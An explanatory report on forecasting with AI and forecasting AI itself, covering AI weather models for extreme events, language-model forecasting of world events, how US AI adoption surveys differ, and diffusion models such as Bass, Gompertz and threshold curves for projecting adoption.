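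Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with a leading physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The AI ensembles forecast record heat and cold better at almost every range from two to ten days. When records were broken by larger margins, the AI ensembles' advantage shrank for wind but grew for heat, partly because the physics model predicted too many extreme heat records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also found that AI models forecast record heat better, including when checked against weather station measurements. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even single-forecast AI models have higher potential accuracy on records than physics models.

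These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary somewhere else in the training data, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from the training data for the whole world. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the training data contains anything that works the same way as the rare event, even if it happened elsewhere.

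Peak winds remain a weakness of AI weather models, partly because of flaws in the recorded outcomes they train on. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI model predicted a cyclone's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated the storms' strongest winds. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most of these models train, also underestimates them.

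Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, reduced this problem with a tiny amount of better data. They trained a model on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of expert-checked records on nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model. An improvement of that size had taken conventional models ten years. For sudden strengthening, hits as a share of all hits, misses and false alarms rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5. The model also had a new design, so the storm records don't account for all of the gain.

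Compute helped because the model is fast enough to run 1,000 simulations instead of the usual 50. The extra simulations matter when a cheap precaution could prevent a huge loss. When the precaution cost a thousandth of the loss, 1,000 simulations seven days ahead were more valuable than 50 simulations five days ahead.

### Forecasting world events

Developers can train language models to forecast elections, wars and economic figures using questions whose answers are now known. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09.

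*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) collected 5,516 yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms. It used 3,762 of them to train a system that searched for news before answering, and 914 later ones to test it. The system's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The small number of questions is a more lasting problem, because a forecast about next year's election can't be scored until next year.

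Compute can produce more questions from the same history. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak et al., 2025) used language models to write roughly 50,000 questions from news articles, then trained a forecasting model on them. This gives the model much more practice, but 50 questions about one war still provide evidence about only that war. Dates also need care, because a model that has seen later news may recall the answer instead of forecasting it.

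Resolved questions are less useful for choosing policies. A model can learn from them to estimate the chance of an invasion, but they don't show what would have happened if a government had imposed sanctions a month earlier.

### Military decisions

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgement more valuable. By judgement they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They expect automation to work best where data is plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics and administration. The goals of command decisions are often disputed, and the data is often poor because wars are rare and enemies hide and deceive.

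Better prediction can't replace judgement. Suppose a model correctly gives a 15% chance of an attack on a base. If the commander considers being attacked unprepared nine times as bad as a needless evacuation, evacuating is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 10%, so the troops should leave. If the commander considers it only three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and they should stay. More data or compute could improve the prediction, but someone would still have to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other.

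Compute can help once people have made that choice. In the patrol work that Kong and colleagues describe, there are 2,118,760 ways to send rangers to 5 of 50 regions, far more than a person could compare. They also propose using language models to turn an official's instructions, such as sending more air marshals on one route during the Olympics, into mathematical goals for a planning program. Officials would then choose among several plans. This would make judgement easier to express, which weakens the claim that judgement will be scarce, but people would still set the priorities.

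### Which shortages compute can relieve

Compute can make up for some missing data, depending on whether the shortage is one of quantity, quality or coverage.

| Use of compute | Shortage it can relieve | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | Quantity, and coverage if similar cases exist elsewhere | Data on similar cases |
| Simulation | Quantity and coverage of rare events | Reliable rules for how the system behaves |
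| Longer reasoning | Quality, by drawing more from the facts of a case | The relevant facts |
| Learning from a few examples | Quantity at a new site or for a new task | A few representative cases |

Epic's models show the value of general pretraining. For hospital readmissions, Waxler and colleagues compared their largest model with models trained only for that task on up to 5 million patient histories. The general model scored 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model.

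Simulation is most promising where the rules are well understood. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, the storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and became stronger than Sandy. Such storms could serve as training data, provided the simulator is right about storms that nobody has observed. Models that generate data purely from past examples are less suitable. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, explains that these models tend to produce typical cases unless developers design them to produce extremes.

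Longer reasoning can help a model connect facts already in a patient's file, such as a new symptom and a drug prescribed years earlier, but it can't reveal the result of a test that nobody ordered.

Learning from a few examples could matter most for small organisations, but better learning methods reduce the data needed to build a system much more than the data needed to test it. A hospital with 20 past cases of a rare complication might get useful advice by putting them all in a capable model's prompt. But it would need other cases to test that advice, and even with 20 more, it could measure an 80% detection rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

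## Measuring how widely AI is used

To estimate how far AI has spread, forecasters start from the adoption rate. Careful surveys put this rate anywhere from 18% to 78% for the United States in late 2025. The surveys differ in who answers, what counts as use and how recent the use must be.

### The main US figures

The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17% and 20% of firms had used it from December 2025 to May 2026. The rate has risen since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultant's tabulation of the Bureau's data, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November.

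Workers report more AI use than firms do. The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of people aged 18 to 64, measures use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 41% of employed adults used it at work in late 2025 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, also includes personal use and people without jobs, and reached 62% in the same quarter. The rate for all adults is probably lower, because the survey leaves out people over 64.

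Executives give the highest figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares these surveys with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior managers. According to those managers, firms that use AI employ 78% of the labour force, and firms that use large language models employ 54%.

| Who counts as a user | Late 2025 | Latest figure found |
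|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | 25% (November 2026) |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| People aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 56% | 62% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% | 78% (November 2025) |

News reports often blur these definitions. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) puts the share of Americans using AI at 57%, based on another Census survey, taken in June 2025. But that survey counted respondents as users if anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. If each adult in a two-adult household had a 35% chance of using AI, independently of the other, 58% of such households would include a user.

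### Counting firms or counting jobs

About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they provide only about a quarter of jobs. Large firms use AI more, so the rate of AI use is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. The table combines Allen's breakdown of firms and jobs with rates of AI use from *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). Willison calculated each rate from Census data as an average over six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

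| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | About 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by each group's share of firms gives an average of about 23%. Weighting it by share of jobs gives about 34%. The true gap is probably wider, because the biggest firms in the top group are likely to use AI more than the smaller ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

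Large firms have higher rates partly because one user can be enough for a firm to count as using AI. If each worker independently had a 5% chance of using AI in a way that the firm would report, a firm with four workers would have a 19% chance of counting (1 − 0.95^4), and a firm with 250 would be almost certain to count. The employment-weighted rate measures the share of workers whose firms use AI, which can be far higher than the share who use it themselves.

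### Why executives report more use

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap between the surveys is probably that they sample and count different things. But weighting by employment explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys of firms. It raises the Census Bureau's rate from 18% to 32%, while the rate in the survey of executives was 78% for almost the same months.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the rest. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives chose from a list of technologies that included robotics, image processing and data processing with machine learning. A firm counted as using AI if it currently used any of them. The Census Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about AI use in the past two weeks, and about a tenth of respondents say they don't know. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel pressure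 to say their firms use AI.

The Census figures may also be too low. In the Bureau's working paper, firms whose workers use AI in their tasks account for 41% of employment. But 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone in those firms used it. More likely, some managers don't know that their staff use AI, or people who answer online surveys use it more than average.

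Other business surveys get high rates from unusual samples. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations regularly used AI, but 36% of the respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a rate of 71% among 1,666 firms in emerging markets, but the survey, by the International Finance Corporation, focused on firms backed by venture capital and private equity.

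### Changes to the Census question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then asked about use "in any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a rate of about 10% just before the change and about 18% just after. Joining the two series would show adoption growing by 80% in a couple of months, almost entirely because the question changed.

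Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 wouldn't fix this, because the jump differed between industries. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services, but from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. The ratio for the whole economy has probably changed over time too, as firms found new uses for AI. The Bureau could have measured the effect by asking both questions at the same time. Instead, the data have a gap just before the change, because a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

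A forecaster should therefore measure growth within each series. Under the first question, AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. Under the second, it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, in response to an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. If use had kept growing at the pace of the previous three months, they would have been about 25.1% and 25.6%. The new wording may have lowered the results slightly, but two surveys are too few to tell. With about 20,000 responses, sampling error alone is at least 0.6 percentage points either way.

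### How often people use AI

All these figures count users (the extensive margin) and don't measure how much each of them uses AI (the intensive margin). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. If 62% of working-age adults are users, about 15% of working-age adults use it every day.

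The pattern at work is similar. In November 2025, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so in the past week and 12% had done so daily. By the second quarter of 2026, weekly use in the same survey was nearly 40%, according to Poleg. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half used AI at work at some point during the year (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, 2026), but only 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026).

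Allen's figures also show that daily use grew because more workers used generative AI. Between November 2024 and November 2025, daily users rose from about 9% to 12% of workers but stayed at about 29% of those who used generative AI at work, so the typical user doesn't seem to have used it more often.

Even daily use can be brief. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. In the UK, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

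Use within firms is limited as well. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at large organisations were scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

AI use is also spread thinly across occupations and tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in 80% of occupations and 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers use generative AI, but in most of these, fewer than half do. People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use it, so job type alone is a poor guide to how far adoption has gone.

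### Subscriptions, revenue and computing use

Business payment records avoid the problem of people misremembering or exaggerating, but they miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp, a corporate card provider, counts the share of its US business customers that pay for an AI product each month. Benaich puts the share at 55.9% for September 2026, more than double the Census rate. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp argues that the old Census question was far too narrow. The jump in the Census rate after the Bureau reworded its question supports that, but Ramp's customers may also adopt new technology earlier than other firms.

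A forecaster who looks only at subscriptions can also underestimate how quickly the number of users is growing. In figures that Epoch AI collected for *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), ChatGPT's paying users rose from 6 million in January 2024 to 20 million in April 2025. Total users rose faster, from 110 million to 500 million, so the paying share fell from 5.5% to 4%.

Revenue depends on both price and quantity. If the price per token fell by 80% while customers tripled their use, revenue would fall by 40%. Revenue can also grow quickly with no increase in users if a few customers, such as software companies, spend much more.

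Computing use, usually counted in tokens, is the most direct measure of how heavily people use AI. OpenAI said in October 2024 that its token volume had grown 50-fold in about a year. The number of ChatGPT users had grown 2.5 to 3 times, so Epoch AI estimated that tokens per user might have grown up to 20-fold. But part of that growth could come from longer answers to the same questions. This problem has since grown, because reasoning models produce many tokens that the user never requested. Token counts are therefore a poor way to count the people who rely on AI, though they work well for forecasting demand for chips.

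### Other countries

Differences between surveys can exceed differences between countries. Yotzov and colleagues cite one UK estimate of 9% of firms for 2023 and another of 49% for 2025. Their own survey is better for comparing countries because they asked the same questions in each one, through the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and, in Australia, Macquarie University. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the share of firms using AI was 78% in the United States, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Yotzov and colleagues describe all four figures as shares of firms, but Allen says the US figure is weighted by employment, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps. In an update covering May to July 2026, which also included Canada, Mexico and South Africa, US firms still reported the highest use.

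Canada's statistics agency found in 2026 that 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI, although planned use had more than doubled since 2024 (Friesen, 2026, *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*).

### Recent trends and firms' expectations

Surveys give conflicting results on whether use at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Hartley and colleagues found a recent fall, while Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey found continued growth. Growth seems more likely, because the rate in the Real-Time Population Survey has risen for six quarters in a row, by 14 percentage points in total, and the Census rate for firms has also risen over the past year. The Real-Time Population Survey rate fell by two points in late 2024 before it began to rise, so one lower reading isn't strong evidence of a reversal.

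Executives expect little further growth in the number of firms using AI. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used it and 75% expected to use it within three years. In the 2026 update, a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI. Firms in most countries forecast less use of generative AI, with the largest expected falls in the United States, the UK and Germany.

These expectations look low given recent growth. The share of UK firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the following winter, more than the six-point rise that firms in the four countries expected over three years. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives predict their own firms' sales and employment well, but only a year ahead and in matters they know well. US firms have also predicted their AI use well over short periods. In last winter's Census survey, 22% expected to use AI within six months, and the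 actual rate in June and July was 21% to 22%.

Firms that already use AI can't raise the adoption rate by using it more, so AI use could grow a lot even if the number of users is expected to rise only a little. Whether that small expected rise also means that adoption is close to its ceiling depends on the curve a forecaster fits.

### Choosing a measure

The measure should match the forecast in its unit (firms, workers or tokens), its period and the minimum amount of use that counts.

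| What the forecast is about | Measure to start from |
|---|---|
| The number of firms using AI | Census rate for firms |
| The number of workers using AI | Real-Time Population Survey, for work |
| Workers who could get access through their employer | Executives' employment-weighted rate, as an upper limit |
| Changes in how people work | Daily use, hours of use and the number of tasks |
| Sales of AI products | Payments and revenue |
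| Demand for AI chips | Tokens processed |

A forecast should also take its starting level and growth rate from the same series, with the same wording throughout. The Census rate grew by 42% between November 2025 and October 2026. Applying that growth to the executives' 78% would give 111% of the labour force.

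## Choosing a model of how technologies spread

A survey series gives a forecaster a few points on an adoption curve. To extend the curve, the forecaster has to assume why people adopt. People may copy earlier users, wait until the technology pays for itself, or do some of each. Models based on these different causes often fit past data equally well, but they imply that different things would stop adoption.

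### Hybrid corn and profitability

The economist Zvi Griliches studied how US farmers switched to hybrid corn seed from the 1930s onwards. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and district:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

F is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and t₀ is the moment of fastest growth. Places differed in when they started, how fast they switched and where they levelled off. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) traced all three differences largely to profit.

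Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama didn't reach that share until after 1948. Southern farmers adopted later partly because breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they expected to sell the most. An industry that uses little AI today may likewise lack a product that suits it.

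Farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, which is 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 to 4 on land that yields 20. Farmers switched fastest in and around Iowa, where yields were high. At a growth rate of b = 1, an area goes from 12% to 88% of its adoption ceiling in four years, and at b = 0.5 it takes eight.

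By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, they had levelled off at 30% to 60% of the corn land because they were profitable only on better or irrigated land. Griliches noted that these ceilings would change if better hybrids arrived.

Profit is hard to separate from social causes in this data because poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together. The western edge of the Corn Belt helps separate the two, since farmers there switched slowly without being especially poor. The logistic formula doesn't explain anything by itself. As Griliches later acknowledged, time is essentially an outside input to the formula, and profit enters only when a researcher compares the fitted curves.

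### Imitation among firms

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, looked at how quickly firms in four industries took up twelve innovations. They included diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. In this account, a firm becomes more likely to adopt as more of its competitors do, because their experience makes the decision less risky and their success puts pressure on it. If every firm will eventually adopt, the simplest version is

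dF/dt = b × F × (1 − F)

and its solution is the logistic curve. Growth is 0.09b when 10% of firms have adopted, because there are few to copy. It reaches 0.25b at 50%, then falls back to 0.09b at 90%, because few firms are left to persuade.

The speed b varied between innovations. Griliches, who described the study before its publication, attributed most of the variation to how profitable the innovation was and how large an initial investment it needed. An AI subscription that a firm can cancel next month should therefore spread faster than an equally profitable system that requires new machinery.

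### Rogers's five groups

The best-known terms for describing adoption come from the sociologist Everett Rogers. His 1958 paper *Categorising the Adopters of Agricultural Practices* sorted farmers into five groups by how early they took up new methods, and his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* applied the groups far beyond farming. JoVE's teaching video *Diffusion of Innovation* gives the usual percentage for each group. These percentages are rounded areas under a normal curve, divided at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date.

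| Group | Usual share | Adoption date | Exact area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | Over 2 standard deviations early | 2.3% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 1 to 2 early | 13.6% |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to 1 early | 34.1% |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to 1 late | 34.1% |
| Laggards | 16% | Over 1 late | 15.9% |

The percentages are a convention, so early adopters are 13.5% of people whether the technology is tractors, televisions or AI. The same person can also belong to different groups for different technologies. An archived profile, *Everett Rogers*, gives the example of a farmer who is early to buy machinery but late to try biological innovations.

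The labels also depend on the ceiling, because the percentages are shares of eventual adopters. With 25% of firms using AI, the technology has reached the early majority if all firms eventually adopt it, but is almost through the late majority if only 30% ever do.

### The Bass model

Mansfield's equation has a gap at the start, because if nobody has adopted there is nobody to imitate. Frank Bass filled it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by letting some people adopt on their own. In each year, the fraction of remaining non-adopters who adopt is

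p + qF

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The constant p measures independent adoption, and q measures the influence of earlier adopters. The remaining non-adopters are 1 − F of the total, so

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

Dividing both sides by (1 − F)(p + qF) and integrating from F = 0 gives

(p + qF) / (p(1 − F)) = e^((p+q)t)

and solving for F gives the curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

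Adoption is fastest where (1 − F)(p + qF) is largest, which is at F = 1/2 − p/(2q). Putting this value into the middle equation makes its left side equal to q/p, so the peak comes at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If p is larger than q, there is no such peak. Adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on.

Typical values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the averages across 213 applications in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990). With these values, new adoptions peak after ln(12.67) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted.

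| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters | New adopters per year, at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 23% | 9.1% |
| 6.2 | 46% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 65% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 81% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 1.1% |

Over the whole curve, only (p/q) × ln(1 + q/p), or about 21%, of adoptions come from the independent term. But those adoptions strongly affect timing. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.03, the peak would come at 9.3 years.

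Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, even though it leaves out prices. *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* offers an explanation, using a version that multiplies the adoption rate by a factor for changes in price and advertising. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, the factor is constant, and the fitted values of p and q in the simple model already include it. The simple model should therefore work until the price starts to fall faster or slower than before.

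*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two extensions that are useful for AI. Guarnera and Sebastiani's accounts for people who stop using the product. With the typical values above, if a tenth of users stop each year and may later return, use levels off at 76% of the potential market instead of 100%. Norton and Bass's models successive generations of a product, each of which takes buyers from the one before. Sales of an old generation can then fall while total use is still growing, so a curve fitted to one AI model's users could wrongly suggest that AI use is declining.

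### Logistic or Gompertz

The Gompertz curve is a common alternative to the logistic:

F(t) = K × e^(−e^(−b(t − t₀)))

On a logistic curve, percentage growth in the number of users falls in proportion to the share of eventual adopters already reached, while on a Gompertz curve it falls by a constant proportion each year. The Gompertz curve is steepest at 1/e, or about 37%, of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. It also has a longer tail, taking 2.7 times as long to go from the steepest point to 90% of the ceiling as to go from 10% to the steepest point. On a logistic curve, these two periods are equal.

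Suppose growth in a technology's use was fastest when 25% of firms had it. A logistic curve implies that use will level off at 50% of firms (25 ÷ 0.5), a Bass curve with typical values implies 54%, and a Gompertz curve implies 68% (25 × e). A forecaster who tries only one curve would miss this uncertainty. The Gompertz curve is a sensible alternative when the remaining firms are likely to adopt much more slowly than the early users did, for example because they face long approval processes.

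### Firms that adopt when it pays

Adoption can follow an S-curve even if no firm copies another. In a threshold model, firms differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts once its benefit exceeds the price.

Suppose firms' annual gains from an AI system follow a lognormal distribution, with a median of $20,000 and about two-thirds of firms gaining between $7,400 and $54,000. The system costs $100,000 a year at launch, and the price falls by 30% annually.

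| Years since launch | Price per year | Firms for which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 5% |
| 2 | $49,000 | 19% |
| 4 | $24,000 | 43% |
| 6 | $11,800 | 70% |
| 8 | $5,800 | 89% |

If the price stopped falling after four years, adoption in the threshold model would stay at 43%, whereas in a basic Bass model it would keep rising because existing users would still attract new ones. In the threshold model, improvements in capability also raise adoption directly. If a better system doubled every firm's benefit in year 4, adoption would jump from 43% to 70% with no change in price.

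The shape of a single adoption curve can't show whether imitation or differences between adopters produced it. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, point out that researchers have derived the Bass equation from each. A high q may therefore reflect a wide spread of incomes instead of strong word of mouth.

To get around this, they compared the ratio q/p for consumer durables across 28 countries. The ratio was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, as a threshold model predicts if richer households buy first. It was also higher for products with competing technical standards, which fits imitation, since buyers have reason to wait and see which standard others choose. Income differences and imitation therefore both seem to affect how products spread.

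A low introductory price can pay for itself if early users bring in later ones, but not if each buyer is only waiting for the price to fall. Forecasters should watch the number of users if they believe in imitation, or prices and what the technology can do if they believe in thresholds.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The hype cycle, a chart from the research company Gartner that often appears in discussions of AI adoption, plots expectations over time. Expectations climb to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, drop into a Trough of Disillusionment, then recover along a Slope of Enlightenment to a Plateau of Productivity. The vertical axis has no unit, so the chart doesn't give forecasters a formula to fit to data or an adoption rate.

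Gartner's recent Hype Cycle placements show how far expectations and use can diverge. In 2025 Gartner put generative AI in the trough (BigDATAwire, 2025), while the share of US workers using it kept rising. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts AI agents at the peak, although only 17% of organisations had deployed any. Reading the chart as an adoption curve would wrongly suggest that agents were more widely used than generative AI.

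Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) calls large language models the most mature technology on its chart and predicts that AI assistants and applications will reach the plateau soon. Generative AI's apparent fit with the curve is weak evidence for the hype cycle, because Gartner's analysts both drew it and decided where each technology sits on it.

The survey behind the chart is more useful to a forecaster. In it, more than 60% of organisations said they expect to have deployed agents within two years. On a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, going from 17% to 60% in two years requires a growth rate of b = 1 per year, which is equivalent to going from 12% to 88% in four years. That is possible, but Gartner (2026) also expects companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

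### Consumers, firms and uses within a firm

For consumers, the Bass model is a good default. People can try a free chatbot without calculating a financial return, and they often hear about it from others. When a survey counts only recent users, it is worth adding the model's term for people who stop using the product. Borrowing p and q from similar products is safer than estimating them from a few early data points, since *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* finds that such estimates are biased.

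A threshold model suits firms better, because they can compare costs with benefits, which vary widely by industry. A forecaster can follow Griliches and fit a separate curve for each industry, with a ceiling based on the share of firms that would profit. Imitation can then affect the speed of adoption, as in Mansfield's work. A single national curve would hide the difference between industries where adoption has levelled off and those where it has barely started.

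Use within firms needs a separate curve from the share of firms that adopt. Almost no Iowa farmer planted hybrids on all of his corn land at the first attempt. Griliches shows that farmers began with a small part and expanded as they became convinced. If 60% of firms use AI for an average of 25% of the tasks it could do, it covers 15% of those tasks, assuming firms have equal numbers of them. Coverage could double if those firms came to use AI for half of the tasks, even if the share of firms using it stayed at 60%.

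For these tasks, the threshold should include the cost of connecting the system to a firm's records, checking its work and retraining staff. The Open University describes a criticism of Rogers that adoption by organisations involves much more than a yes-or-no decision, especially for systems they can't buy off the shelf, such as factory robots. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. AI that requires firms to change how they work will probably spread more slowly inside them than hybrid corn did on farms, because a farmer could plant hybrids in one more field each spring without reorganising the farm.

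## Deciding how far along the curve AI is

Early survey data can't show how far along the curve AI is, because they contain very little information about the ceiling.

### Two ceilings that fit the same data

The Census Bureau originally asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), a Census working paper, reports that 5.4% of firms did in February 2024, and Tabarrok gives about 5% for that winter. By the end of June 2025, the share was about 9%. Allen notes that this matched firms' expectations in January, when around 9% expected to be using AI within six months.

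Take 5% in early February 2024 and 9% at the end of June 2025, 1.4 years later. On a logistic curve, ln(F/(K − F)) rises by the same amount every year, where F is use and K is the ceiling. That yearly amount is the speed, b. With a ceiling of 100%,

b = (ln(9/91) − ln(5/95)) ÷ 1.4 = (−2.31 + 2.94) ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.45

The inflection point comes when the logarithm reaches zero. That takes another 2.31 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 5.1 years, which puts it in the second half of 2030. With a ceiling of 20%, the same calculation gives b = 0.64 and an inflection point four months after June 2025.

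| Ceiling | Inflection point | Use at end of 2025 | Mid-2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Late 2025 | 10.6% | 15% | 19% |
| 50% | Mid-2028 | 10.9% | 18% | 33% |
| 100% | Second half of 2030 | 11.0% | 20% | 43% |

All three curves pass exactly through both data points. At the end of 2025 they are at most 0.4 percentage points apart, about the sampling error of a single survey. The Bureau broadened the question in November 2025, so later results can't be used to check which curve was right.

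Small errors in the data matter less than the ceiling. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, puts AI use at 4.6% at the start of 2024. The curve with a 100% ceiling reaches 46% by the end of 2029 if it starts from that figure, and 38% if it starts from 5.4% at the end of February 2024.

### Why early fits tend to put the ceiling too low

With more than two data points, a forecaster can have a computer estimate the ceiling as well as the speed, but the result is often misleading. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Van den Bulte and Lilien noted that the Bass model's estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation, whenever that was.

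Across twelve innovations, each 10% increase in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the estimated strength of imitation, q, by about 10%. If that pattern held while adoption doubled, a forecaster's estimate of the ceiling would rise from 30% to about 43%, even with no errors in the calculations.

The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model can't be the only cause. The early part of the curve doesn't contain enough information to estimate three constants accurately. In realistic conditions the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, there were fewer observations, or adoption was further from its ceiling. Van den Bulte and Lilien also tried more flexible models on six innovations, and the estimates shifted even more.

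Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 logistic fits on simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. But a forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. In the two-ceiling example, the mid-2025 figure of 9% is almost half of one ceiling and less than a tenth of the other.

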